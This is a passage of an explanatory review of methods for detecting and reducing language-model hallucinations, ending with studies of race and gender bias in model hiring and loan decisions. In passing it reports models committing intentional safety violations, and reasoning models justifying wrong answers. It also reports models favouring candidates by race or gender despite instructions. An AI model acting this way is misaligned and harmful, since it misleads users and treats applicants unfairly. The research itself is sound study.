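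Telling a model the penalty for an error doesn't reliably make it cautious either. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) stated penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer, but ten models still answered almost every question on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Kalai and colleagues found that four frontier models declined more as the stated threshold rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below the zero they would have earned by declining every question. The two studies used different models and questions, and both found too little caution when errors were heavily penalized.

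Wang and colleagues then had software decide whether to give the model's answer. It withheld the answer if the model's stated confidence was below *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). At penalties of 10 or more, this improved every model's score on the exam, but all ten still scored below zero. An outside rule like this can't correct bad confidence estimates. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, stated an average confidence of 91%, and the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 84 points.

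Other researchers are trying to make models respond to stated stakes. *I-CALM* (2026) puts payoffs in the prompt without changing the model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trains the model to follow a confidence target, after an earlier training method failed to make behaviour vary with the target.

Another objection is commercial. Futurism's *Cure Worse Than the Disease* describes an essay by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, who argues that measuring confidence would raise costs and that frequent refusals would drive users away. That may be true of a consumer chatbot, but a hospital has more reason to pay for a system that sometimes declines to answer, provided that staff have another source to consult.

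### Asking the model to check itself

The check that requires the fewest resources uses the same model. In Chain-of-Verification, one of the methods Huang reviews, the model writes a draft, turns its claims into questions, answers those questions separately and then revises the draft. For instance, if the draft gives a maximum dose of 40 mg, the model gets the question "What is the maximum dose?" without the sentence that contains the number. This separation makes the model less likely to repeat an error just because it appears in the draft.

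Rechecking an answer can expose a contradiction or a missing step, but the model still relies on the same learned information. If it learned the wrong dose, it may well give it again. Huang cites tests on reasoning tasks in which models that tried again without outside feedback kept their errors or made new ones.

Whether such a check helps overall depends on how good the first draft was. Let *a* be the share of answers that start out right, *f* the share of wrong answers that the check fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy then changes by

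(1 − *a*) × *f* − *a* × *b*.

Suppose a self-check corrects 20% of a model's wrong answers but makes 5% of its right answers wrong. A model that starts at 50% accuracy gains 7.5 points, one that starts at 80% gains nothing, and one that starts at 95% loses almost 4 points. A self-check that helped a weak model can therefore harm a more accurate successor, so deployers should count corrections and new errors separately.

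### Agreement across samples

Another approach is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, and see whether the answers agree. Comparing the wording would exaggerate disagreement, because "30 days" and "one month from today" may mean the same thing. Semantic entropy therefore groups answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. If *pᵢ* is the share of answers in group *i*, then

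semantic entropy = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

Suppose a lawyer asks about a filing deadline ten times. Six answers say 30 days, three say 60 and one says 90. The entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten matching answers would give 0, and ten different ones about 2.30. The system can decline, or send the question to a person, when the entropy exceeds a chosen limit.

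This works best when the model is making something up, because invented details tend to vary from one attempt to the next. It fails when the model has learned something false. If many web pages repeat a misconception, or a legislature changed the deadline after the model's training ended, the model may give the same wrong answer ten times. The entropy will then be 0, making the false answer appear as reliable as possible.

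Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, found that individual measures of this kind varied widely in performance between models and datasets, so they combined several. For each measure, their method compares a new question's score with those of questions the model is known to have answered correctly. If 4 of 99 such questions score at least as high as the new one, it gets a *p*-value of (1 + 4) ÷ (1 + 99) = 5%. The method flags the question if any *p*-value is low enough after a correction for using several measures.

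The combination was more consistent than the single measures on four families of models that are now old. Its mathematical guarantee limits only false alarms (correct answers that the method flags), not missed hallucinations, which matter more in a clinic.

### Reading the activations

A deployer with open weights can also look for signs of error inside the model using a probe, a small classifier that takes the model's activations as input. To build one, researchers run the model on statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations at a chosen layer, and train the classifier to predict the labels. The deployer can then use the probe to score a claim without sampling ten answers.

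If most of the false statements in a probe's training set contain the word "not", the probe may learn to detect negation instead of falsehood. Huang recommends controls such as paraphrases and matched statements with the labels reversed. Good results on one controlled set of statements are therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on discharge summaries.

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) argues that a model's activations may often lack the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones, in which case a better classifier would not help. Truthfulness probes generalise poorly, and models make some factual errors with high internal confidence. Researchers have trained models to confess to intentional safety violations, but that ability did not carry over to hallucinations.

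Even a fairly accurate probe raises many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 claims are false, and a probe catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of the true ones. It flags 40 false claims and 95 true ones, and misses the other 10 false claims. Checking only the flagged claims could save a reviewer a lot of reading, but automatically deleting them would remove more than twice as many true claims as false ones.

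### Checking against outside sources

Comparing a draft with a current register, a court opinion or a patient's chart can reveal an error that the model would repeat each time it was asked. RARR, another method in Huang's review, searches for evidence about a finished draft, checks whether the draft agrees with it, and revises unsupported claims while trying to preserve the draft's intended meaning.

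Its developers compared it with EFEC, an editor trained on examples of corrections. Both received the same evidence and the same 150 passages, which a model had written to answer questions from Natural Questions.

| Editor | Gain in attribution score | Drafts whose original intent survived |
|---|---|---|
| RARR | 8.0 points | 90% |
| EFEC | 12.9 points | 16% |

The attribution score measures how well people judge the text to be supported by the evidence. EFEC scored higher but fully preserved the intent of only about 24 of the 150 passages, compared with 135 for RARR. The two editors ranked in the same order on reasoning chains and conversational answers. An editor can raise its attribution score by replacing a difficult claim with a safe one that the evidence supports. In a legal memo, that could remove the argument the client needed.

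Like other measures of faithfulness, the attribution score can rise even when the evidence is out of date. Outside evidence is the most independent of these checks, but its quality depends on the collection it comes from.

### What declining costs

Any check that makes a system decline will probably also remove some right answers. Three quantities describe the exchange:

- coverage is the number of questions answered divided by the number asked;
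- error among answered questions, or selective error, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions answered;
- error per question asked is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions, which equals coverage times selective error.

For gpt-5-thinking-mini, coverage was 48%, selective error was 26 ÷ 48 = 54%, and error per question asked was 26%. For o4-mini, the figures were 99%, 76% and 75%. The AA-Omniscience hallucination rate divides errors by the number of questions a model didn't get right, which would give 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini and 99% for o4-mini. Someone could therefore honestly report gpt-5-thinking-mini's "error rate" as 26%, 33% or 54%, depending on the denominator.

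Kalai and colleagues measured the downside of a simple agreement check on the SimpleQA questions. The model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it declined. The shares below are calculated from the accuracy and the penalised scores in the 2026 paper, so rounding could shift them by about a percentage point.

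| Model | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Selective error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 99% | 28% |
| with the check | 61% | 9% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 93% | 47% |
| with the check | 42% | 14% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 96% | 49% |
| with the check | 36% | 15% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 67% | 45% |
| with the check | 34% | 20% | 54% | 37% |

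For every 100 questions, the check removed 32 wrong answers and 13 right ones from Grok 4's output. That would lower the model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but it is worthwhile for most high-stakes uses. Even so, 29% of the remaining answers were wrong, which is far too many for a clinic. The models answered these hard questions without documents, so the rates don't carry over to a system with retrieval. The check also needs three calls to the model instead of one.

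These systems differ from the models in the earlier proof that every model must hallucinate because they can decline to answer. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) shows that allowing a system to decline turns that kind of impossibility into a trade-off between hallucination and coverage. For example, a program that answers only from a fixed list of verified facts and declines everything else never hallucinates, but it isn't much use for anything off the list.

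A system can answer part of a question and decline the rest. If a document gives the place of an accident but not the date, the system should give the place and say that the date is missing. A refusal rate for whole questions won't show whether a system can do this, so testers need to score individual claims as well.

### Conformal factuality

Conformal factuality withholds individual claims and uses checked examples to set the threshold for doing so. For example, a hospital might want no more than 10% of its assistant's answers to contain a false claim.

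1. Staff collect 99 questions like those the assistant will face, and the model drafts an answer to each. These examples form the calibration set.
2. Software splits each draft into separate claims and gives each claim a confidence score, such as the share of repeated answers that agree with it.
3. Experts check the claims against a reference. For each draft, the software records *s*, the highest score that any false claim received, or zero if every claim was true. Deleting all claims that score *s* or less would leave no false claims in that draft.
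4. The software sorts the 99 values of *s* from smallest to largest and picks the threshold *q*. With *n* examples and an allowed error of *α*, it takes the value in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so *q* is the 90th smallest.
5. When the assistant is in use, the software deletes every claim that scores *q* or less.

If the threshold *q* is 0.80 and a draft has claims scoring 0.97, 0.91, 0.74 and 0.40, the first two stay and the other two are removed, though one or both of those may be true.

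A doctor's new question also has a value of *s*, which is unknown. If the question comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions when all the values are sorted from lowest to highest. If it falls in the first 90, it is no higher than *q*, so every false claim in the draft scores *q* or less and the software deletes it. The final answer therefore has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims.

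This is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so it doesn't mean that each answer has a 90% chance of being free of false claims. If 90% of questions are routine and 10% are about rare diseases, the hospital can meet its target with clean answers to 95% of the routine questions but only 45% of the others, because 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. A hospital that needs the guarantee for rare diseases has to calibrate on them separately. The true share of clean answers also depends on which 99 examples the staff happen to collect. With continuous scores, it would usually lie between about 83% and 95%.

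Stricter targets need more examples. To allow an error of 1%, the hospital needs at least 99. With exactly 99, the threshold is the highest value of *s* in the set, so one confidently stated falsehood can make the software delete most of what the assistant writes. With fewer than 99, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, and the only safe option is to delete everything.

The guarantee no longer holds when new questions stop resembling the calibration set. This can happen when a clinic starts seeing different patients, a guideline changes, the vendor updates the model, or staff start saving the assistant for their hardest cases. The guarantee also depends on the reference the experts used to check the claims. If that was an outdated guideline, the method will keep outdated claims, and its error rate will still look precise.

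The guarantee also does not require the answer to be useful, since an empty answer contains no false claims. Deleting a claim can make a true answer dangerous. "The usual dose is 40 mg" may be correct, but a patient with kidney disease could be harmed if the software has deleted the next sentence, which called for a lower dose. The hospital should therefore measure how much the method removes and have clinicians read what remains.

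The same kind of calibration can apply to whole answers. In conformal abstention, the system samples several responses, measures how similar they are, and declines to answer if the similarity falls below a calibrated threshold. Withholding the whole answer avoids misleading fragments but discards more correct material.

### Longer reasoning and more samples

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. This helps when the model can work out the answer, but the steps can't supply a fact it never learned, such as a person's birthday. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

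Findings on whether reasoning reduces factual errors in general are mixed. OpenAI reported in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinated significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites several studies from 2024 and 2025 in which reasoning often raised hallucination rates and made models worse at declining to answer. It suggests that reasoning models learn to complete a line of reasoning, and so justify a wrong answer when they should stop.

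The tests by Wang and colleagues included DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam. With reasoning, the average gap between its stated confidence and its accuracy fell from 74 to 47 points. Its confidence also became more useful for deciding which answers to keep. The researchers discarded the least confident answers first and averaged the accuracy of the rest over every possible cut-off. Reasoning raised this average from 13% to 43%, though some of the increase must come from the model getting more questions right. But the model didn't act on its improved confidence estimates. It still answered too often, and at penalties of 10 or more it scored well below zero with or without reasoning.

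Sampling more answers has a clearer effect, but it depends on how the system uses them. When Kalai and colleagues told the models never to decline and had them choose the better of two answers, accuracy rose by only 1 or 2 points. When the system declined if the two answers disagreed, wrong answers fell by about a third for Claude Opus 4.5 and by about two-thirds for the other three models. A second answer therefore seems more useful for deciding when to decline than for improving accuracy. All four models have newer successors, and a deployer would need to repeat the test on its own questions.

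## Changing word choice and internal activity to favour true statements

Declining to answer is a poor outcome when the model could have answered correctly. Sometimes a wrong word scores slightly higher than the right one even though the fact is in the prompt or the model has learned it. Decoding methods try to correct this by changing how the software chooses each token, and steering methods by editing the activations that produce the scores. Neither adds evidence, so neither can supply a fact that is missing from both the prompt and the model.

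### Comparing two predictions

Contrastive decoding uses two predictions of the next token: a preferred one and a reference one that lacks some useful information. A token gains if it is more likely under the preferred prediction. Huang gives a general form for the score of a token *w*:

*s*(*w*) = *a* log *p*₊(*w*) − *b* log *p*₋(*w*),

where *p*₊ is the preferred probability, *p*₋ is the reference probability, and *a* and *b* set how much each counts. The reference can come from a smaller model, from the same model without the supplied document, or from one of the model's early layers. The choice matters because the comparison rewards whatever the reference lacks. If the software weakens a model to make it hallucinate, that model may also lose some of its grasp of ordinary language.

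The software also has to exclude tokens that are very unlikely under the preferred prediction. Suppose a nonsensical word has a probability of 0.001 in the preferred prediction and 0.00001 in the reference, a ratio of 100. Ranking by ratio alone would put it above a sensible word with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, a ratio of 6. A common rule excludes any token less than a tenth as likely as the most likely token in the preferred prediction.

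### Making the model follow the document

Models sometimes ignore a document in the prompt. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, describe giving LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta, a text that listed Argentina's World Cup wins in 1978, 1986 and 2022. Asked how many times Argentina had won, the model still answered "Two". Their remedy, context-aware decoding, predicts each token twice, with the passage and without it, and then sets

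new probability ∝ *p*(with) × (*p*(with) ÷ *p*(without))^*α*,

where *α* is the strength of the adjustment and ∝ means that the software rescales the results to add up to one.

Take the office-holder again, this time with an up-to-date passage. The new name has a probability of 0.4 with the passage and 0.05 without it. The old name, which the model learned in training, has 0.5 with the passage and 0.8 without it. Ordinary decoding would pick the old name. With a strength of 1, the two names get

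new name: 0.4 × (0.4 ÷ 0.05) = 3.2

old name: 0.5 × (0.5 ÷ 0.8) ≈ 0.31

Counting only these two candidates, the new name now has a probability of 3.2 ÷ 3.51, or about 91%. A strength of 0.5 would give it about 74%.

This calculation does not depend on whether the passage is right. Suppose a passage misprints the year of the Civil Rights Act as 1946, and the model gives 1946 the same probabilities it gave the new name and 1964 the same probabilities it gave the old one. The wrong year then gets a probability of 91%.

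The method's most striking results come from NQ-Swap, a test that rewards this behaviour. Each question comes with a supporting document in which the correct name has been replaced with a random one, and a model scores a point by repeating the false name. Context-aware decoding raised LLaMA-30B's score from 9.6% to 37.7%, which is good evidence of faithfulness but not of factuality. With the original documents, where the faithful answer is also the true one, the same model improved from 23.8% to 34.0%. The larger version of FLAN-T5, which already used the documents well, fell from 85.5% to 82.5%. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop to FLAN-T5's training on those questions.

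The method is therefore better suited to tasks that require faithfulness than to tasks that require factuality. Huang suggests testing it on correct passages, misleading passages and passages that omit the answer.

A variant called contrastive decoding with abstention handles cases where neither the model's memory nor the passage can answer the question. It mixes the token scores from three prompts: one with the question alone, one with the passage added, and one that tells the model to decline. The weights depend on the model's confidence, so the model can still give a wrong answer when it is confident in it. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) aims to keep the basic method from making answers worse, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) develops another version to keep answers faithful to the context.

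### Comparing late layers with early ones

*DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), short for decoding by contrasting layers, takes the reference prediction from inside the model. It computes token scores from earlier layers as well as the final one, giving the prediction the model would make if it stopped at each layer. At each step, it searches a chosen range of earlier layers for the one whose prediction differs most from the final layer's, then ranks tokens by the ratio of their probability at the final layer to their probability at the selected layer.

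Suppose a user asks for the capital of Washington State. Seattle sounds plausible and has a probability of 0.45 at both layers, while Olympia rises from 0.05 at the earlier layer to 0.35 at the later one. Dividing each city's later probability by its earlier one gives 1 for Seattle and 7 for Olympia. If only these two cities are compared, Olympia therefore has a probability of 7 ÷ 8, or about 88%.

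The idea is based on the observation that LLaMA-7B's predictions of names and dates were still changing in the last layers, while its predictions of words such as "was" had settled by the middle. A late change does not guarantee that the prediction is true, because it can also come from an instruction taking effect or from the model becoming more confident in a mistake. A misconception learned in training may emerge late, just as Olympia does, and Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that DoLa cannot correct it. The best range of layers to use as the reference also varied by task. Later layers worked better for short factual answers and earlier ones for long paragraphs and arithmetic, so a deployer would need labelled examples from its own task to choose.

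Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, such as how long someone must wait before reporting a missing person. An automatic judge marks each answer as true or false and as informative or uninformative. "I have no comment" counts as true but uninformative. The table splits the LLaMA-33B results into three groups, calculated from the published scores. The middle row shows plain contrastive decoding, with the smaller LLaMA-7B as the reference.

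| LLaMA-33B | True and informative | True but uninformative | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 31.7% | 30.8% | 37.5% |
| Smaller model as reference | 36.7% | 44.8% | 18.5% |
| DoLa | 49.1% | 7.3% | 43.6% |

DoLa raised the share of answers that were both true and informative by 17 percentage points, but the share that were true fell from 62.5% to 56.4%. The gain came from the model answering more often. "I have no comment" fell from 38.1% of answers to 8.2%, and some of the new answers were false. For example, the model declined to answer a question about the effects of red shoes under ordinary decoding. With DoLa, it wrote that red shoes make it harder to hide, which the judge marked false.

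For every 100 questions, users would get about 17 more useful answers and 6 more false ones. If declining to answer does neither good nor harm, this is an improvement only when the harm from a false answer is less than about 2.9 times the benefit of a useful one. DoLa looked better on the other three sizes of LLaMA, where truthfulness rose by 4 to 12 points.

Using the smaller model as the reference halved the number of false answers, although the joint score was lower than DoLa's. The prompt offered "I have no comment" as a reply, and Chuang and colleagues suspect that the comparison promoted this phrase by accident because the smaller model was worse at following prompts. The method also lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems from 33.8% to 28.4%. It is hard to recommend, but a clinic choosing by the joint score would have picked the option with the most false answers.

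DoLa adds only 1% to 8% to the time needed to generate text, but it may be unreliable. *Steering off Course* (2025) retested it on many open models, along with two methods that edit a model's internals, and found all three "extremely brittle across models and tasks".

### Adding a direction to the activations

Steering starts from the observation that a model's activations often differ, on average, between true and false statements. To build a steering vector, researchers run the model on examples of both, record the activations at a chosen layer, and subtract one average from the other:

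*v* = average for true statements − average for false statements.

While the model is in use, the software replaces the activations *h* at that layer with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength. Suppose each activation had only two numbers, averaging (0.8, 0.2) for true statements and (0.2, 0.4) for false ones. Then *v* is (0.6, −0.2), and a strength of 0.5 moves an activation of (0.3, 0.5) to (0.6, 0.4). Real models have thousands of numbers at each layer, and the remaining layers process the edited activations before the model scores any token.

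The best-known version for truthfulness is *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023). They edited attention heads, the components in each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. They turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-and-answer pairs labelled true or false, ran LLaMA-7B on them, and trained a separate probe on the output of each head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of held-out pairs correctly. Li and colleagues then shifted the outputs of only the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, at every token the model wrote. They set the direction of each shift using the difference between the head's average outputs on true and false pairs. Using the probes' own directions instead gave a smaller improvement.

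The share of answers both true and informative rose from 30.5% to 42.3%. Random directions raised that share only to 31.2%, so the gain depended on which directions were used. Unlike DoLa on LLaMA-33B, the intervention also reduced false answers, from 68.4% to 54.9%, though that is still more than half. It also made the model less fluent. Cross-entropy, which measures how poorly a model predicts ordinary web text, rose from 2.16 to 2.41, which corresponds to giving the actual next token about 22% less probability at a typical step.

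Vicuna, a chat model built from LLaMA, improved more, from 51.5% to 74.0%. But the share of its answers that were true yet uninformative rose from about 4% to 15%, and the typical probability it gave the actual next token fell by about half.

The same paper also compared methods when each could use only 5% of the questions. The intervention scored 43.5%, putting worked examples in the prompt scored 49.5%, and doing both scored 51.4%. Someone with only a text interface could therefore have done better than the researchers did by editing activations alone.

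Li and colleagues also applied the directions from TruthfulQA, without adjusting them, to other tests. Accuracy in choosing the true answer over a plausible false one rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. These gains are small, but they suggest that the intervention also works on questions it was not fitted to.

### Choosing the strength, or removing a direction

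A fixed steering strength doesn't suit every question. Fatahi Bayat, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhanced Language Model Truthfulness with Learnable Intervention and Uncertainty Expression*, steered models at five strengths and found that the strength needed for a correct answer varied between questions, and that no strength worked for some. Even at the best of the five, steering raised Llama-2-Chat-13B's combined score for truthfulness and accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 52.4 to 52.8, and Vicuna-7B's score fell from 43.1 to 41.5. The prompts, scoring and directions differed from those of Li and colleagues, so the results aren't directly comparable, but a large gain in one set-up doesn't guarantee one in another.

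Fatahi Bayat and colleagues trained a classifier to select an answer it predicted to be accurate from all five, and to decline if there was none. On Natural Questions, this raised Llama-2-Chat-7B's score from 29.2 to 38.8, compared with 31.7 for the best fixed strength. Some of that gain probably came from declining, which the score rewards. A newer system, *LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), trains an agent to choose a temporary edit for each input. Its gains were modest for the added complexity, at 2.06 points on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA and 2.71 on TriviaQA.

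Spectral editing changes the size of the edit in another way. Researchers record activations for neutral, truthful and hallucinated examples, then measure which patterns in the neutral activations vary together with those in the other two sets. A matrix decomposition ranks these shared patterns, each of which is a direction in the space of activations. The method builds one projection that keeps the directions most closely shared with the truthful examples, and another that removes those most closely shared with the hallucinated ones. In the simplest case, removing a single direction *u* of length 1 means replacing *h* with

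*h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*,

where *u* · *h* measures how much of *u* the activation contains. An activation with none of it stays the same, and one with a lot changes a great deal, whereas a fixed steering vector moves every activation by the same amount. Researchers use similar projections to remove directions associated with race or gender. As with probes, the result depends on the examples: if the hallucinated answers are also longer than the truthful ones, the projection may remove length instead of error.

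### When steering works

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) built steering vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven helped on average, but they often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual examples. Steering worked better when the differences between positive and negative examples pointed in a similar direction. A deployer can check this before steering by computing the difference for each pair and measuring how closely the differences align.

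In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether steering would succeed for individual answers. They produced 1.4 million steered answers from three small models, covering 150 concepts such as using emojis or adopting a persona. Another model labelled each answer as too weakly steered, successfully steered, or steered so strongly that it no longer made sense. Only about 11% to 23% succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates average over many steering strengths, including some that were obviously too low or too high, so a well-tuned system would do better. But the best strength varied widely between concepts, and one method sometimes needed values 20 times larger than another.

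The predictor compares the model's activations with and without steering over at most the first six tokens. On concepts it had not seen in training, it scored about 0.7 on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance over the three outcomes and equals 1 for a perfect predictor. Developers can use it to abandon a bad steering setting early instead of generating and judging the whole answer. Such a predictor would be harder to build for truth, because a judge can see whether an answer contains emojis but needs outside evidence to label an answer about a drug dose.

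Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, suggest one reason why steering often damages the text. Most steering vectors come from finished answers, so they capture signs that a behaviour has already occurred, and these signs were poor predictors of what a reasoning model would do later. The researchers instead trained probes on the intermediate reasoning steps. Their system has the model write several candidate sentences, uses a probe to choose the most promising one, and continues from there. It avoids almost all the loss of quality because it never edits the activations. They studied behaviours including refusal and flattery, but not factual accuracy, so they did not test whether the method reduces hallucination.

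### Side effects on accuracy and evidence

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) asked how much steering a model can take before it gets worse at other things. Raj steered seven behaviours, including hallucination, up and down in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which made 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the steering strength that had the largest effect while keeping losses on three general tests within a limit, then tested that same strength on new questions.

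With a limit of one percentage point, not steering was the best choice in 32 combinations. Only 9 of the other 24 settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit on the new questions, compared with 40 of 55 under a three-point limit. The one-point result partly reflects statistical uncertainty, because a setting failed if its confidence interval extended beyond the limit. But the three-point settings also lowered accuracy on a mathematics test outside the protected set by an average of 10 points. The drop was clear in only 14 of the 56 cases. A hospital that checked only general knowledge might miss damage to dose calculations.

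The results for hallucination depended on the form of the test. On multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, steering moved the answers in the intended direction in seven of eight cases. In free text, a judge scored hallucination from 0 to 4. The unsteered models averaged 1.86, and steering in *either* direction gave about 2.08, so steering against hallucination made the written answers slightly worse. Raj used only 24 prompts per model here, and nobody checked the judge against human ratings. Even so, most high-stakes uses involve written answers, and a multiple-choice result is weak evidence for those.

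Steering a model towards faithfulness can make it more easily misled by irrelevant or misleading passages. Goyal and Daumé (2026) found this in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, which tested five steering methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering made the models better at using a passage that contradicted what they had learned. Their fluency, general test scores and accuracy without a passage mostly held up, so the usual checks would have missed the problem. Context-aware decoding has a similar problem. A test set for a retrieval system therefore needs some passages that the model should ignore.

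### Large models and closed ones

Much of the evidence on truthfulness comes from TruthfulQA, which is often used both to build the steering vector and to test it. *TruthX* (2024) reports an average gain of 20% on TruthfulQA across 13 models. *Steer2Edit* (2026) builds its truthfulness vector from one part of the dataset and evaluates on another. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) uses a tenth of the questions, half to extract the vector and half (about 40) to test it. Splitting the questions prevents direct copying of answers, but TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids popular myths, which is a different skill from reporting a filing deadline correctly.

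None of these studies shows a gain in factual accuracy on a current frontier model. DoLa's largest test used LLaMA-65B in 2023. The 2026 studies by Raj and by Goyal and Daumé tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues tested models with up to 3 billion. Kortukov and colleagues steered a model with 20 billion parameters and read the activations of one with 32 billion, but they studied behaviours other than factual accuracy. Raj warns that the results may not carry over to larger models or to mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. A deployer with a large open-weight model would have to test these methods itself, using written answers from its own task.

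A customer who can only send and receive text can't use any of these methods. Context-aware decoding needs the least access, but the customer's software must still get token scores with and without the passage and choose each token itself. An interface that returns scores for only a few top tokens may leave out one of the two scores in the ratio. DoLa, the steering methods, Fan and colleagues' predictor and Kortukov and colleagues' sentence selection all need access to the model's internals.

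The vendor could apply some of these methods for the customer. Inference-Time Intervention adds the same constant to every token, so an engineer can store it in the model's parameters with almost no extra computation when the model runs. The customer would then need to know which version was running, because the change could affect other tasks. The customer can still put worked examples in the prompt, and ask important questions both with and without the document. If the two answers differ, someone should check the document before relying on either.

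## Removing race and gender from the decision

Some tools that make a model's statements more accurate can also reduce its use of race or gender. An employer can first try two simpler measures that need only a text interface: telling the model to ignore these attributes, or deleting them from the application.

### Telling the model to ignore an attribute

In an early experiment, instructions seemed almost enough to keep race and gender from affecting a language model's decisions. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) had a language model draft yes-or-no questions about decisions such as granting a loan, a visa or parole, and kept 70 of them. They wrote a version of each question for every combination of nine ages, three genders and five races, and put the resulting 9,450 questions to Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model.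 A yes always favoured the person described.

The discrimination score for a group is its log odds of a yes minus those of the baseline, a 60-year-old white man. Log odds are the natural logarithm of *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of a yes. If the baseline gets a yes 50% of the time, a group with a score of 1 gets one 73% of the time. Without any instruction, Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and people who were not white, and disfavoured people over 60. The race effects were smaller when names replaced explicit labels.

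The researchers then added sentences to the end of each question. One version said that a quirk in the system made it necessary to include the full profile, that the law forbade considering protected characteristics, and that the model should decide as if it had seen a redacted copy. The average score fell to about 0.15, which would turn a 50% chance into about 54%. The new decisions correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones. This correlation matters because a model that gave everyone the same answer would also score zero for discrimination.

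These profiles were single paragraphs, much shorter and tidier than a real application. *Discrimination by LLMs* (2025) extended the same templates to Dutch and tested them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. It found similar biases when the models made decisions, but none when they only summarised the text.

### Adding the details of a real vacancy

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether such instructions still work when the prompt is more like one an employer would use. They took 120 real résumés from information technology workers, dropped nine very long ones to save memory, and gave each remaining résumé names and pronouns suggesting a Black or white man or woman. They then asked GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and four open-weight models from Google and Mistral whether to interview each candidate.

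Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions:

- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal;
- a warning adapted from Tamkin and colleagues against both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups;
- advice to look for hidden assumptions, such as a requirement that the job doesn't really need;
- a long statement on fairness, which warned that favouring either race replaces one bias with another.

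With only the résumé and a basic prompt, the average racial gap was at most 2 percentage points in every model. When Karvonen and Marks added the company's name, the job's location and text about company culture from Meta's public careers page, the gaps grew to as much as 12 points, always in favour of Black candidates. Averaged over the four instructions, Claude 4 Sonnet recommended interviews for Black candidates 9 points more often than for white ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash 8 points and GPT-4o 7 points. Gender gaps were usually smaller and favoured women. GPT-4o already favoured women by about 4 points in the basic setting, despite the instructions.

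No wording worked best for every model. With the warning adapted from Tamkin and colleagues, Mistral Small 24B had a racial gap of 4 points, compared with 13 to 15 under the other three instructions, but Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 11. Gemini had a similar gap under the long statement, which explicitly warned against such a preference. The experiment didn't test a prompt without any of the four instructions, so it doesn't show how much they helped.

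Karvonen and Marks suspected that Meta's language about varied backgrounds was causing the preference, but the gaps stayed about the same when they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction with text about company culture from General Motors and Palantir. It remains unclear why the added details bring out the bias.

With the Meta text, asking for one or two sentences of reasoning before the answer reduced the average racial gaps to between 0 and 4 points. The gaps rose again to roughly 5 to 8 points when the prompt also told the model to accept only candidates in about the top 10%. An employer could therefore test a prompt, find little bias, and then increase it by adding one sentence about how competitive the job is.

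Instructions have worked poorly in other tests too. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, gave five models 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format, using twelve pairs of male and female names. Female names raised the overall score by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models in Japanese to completely disregard the candidate's name and gender lowered the difference to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

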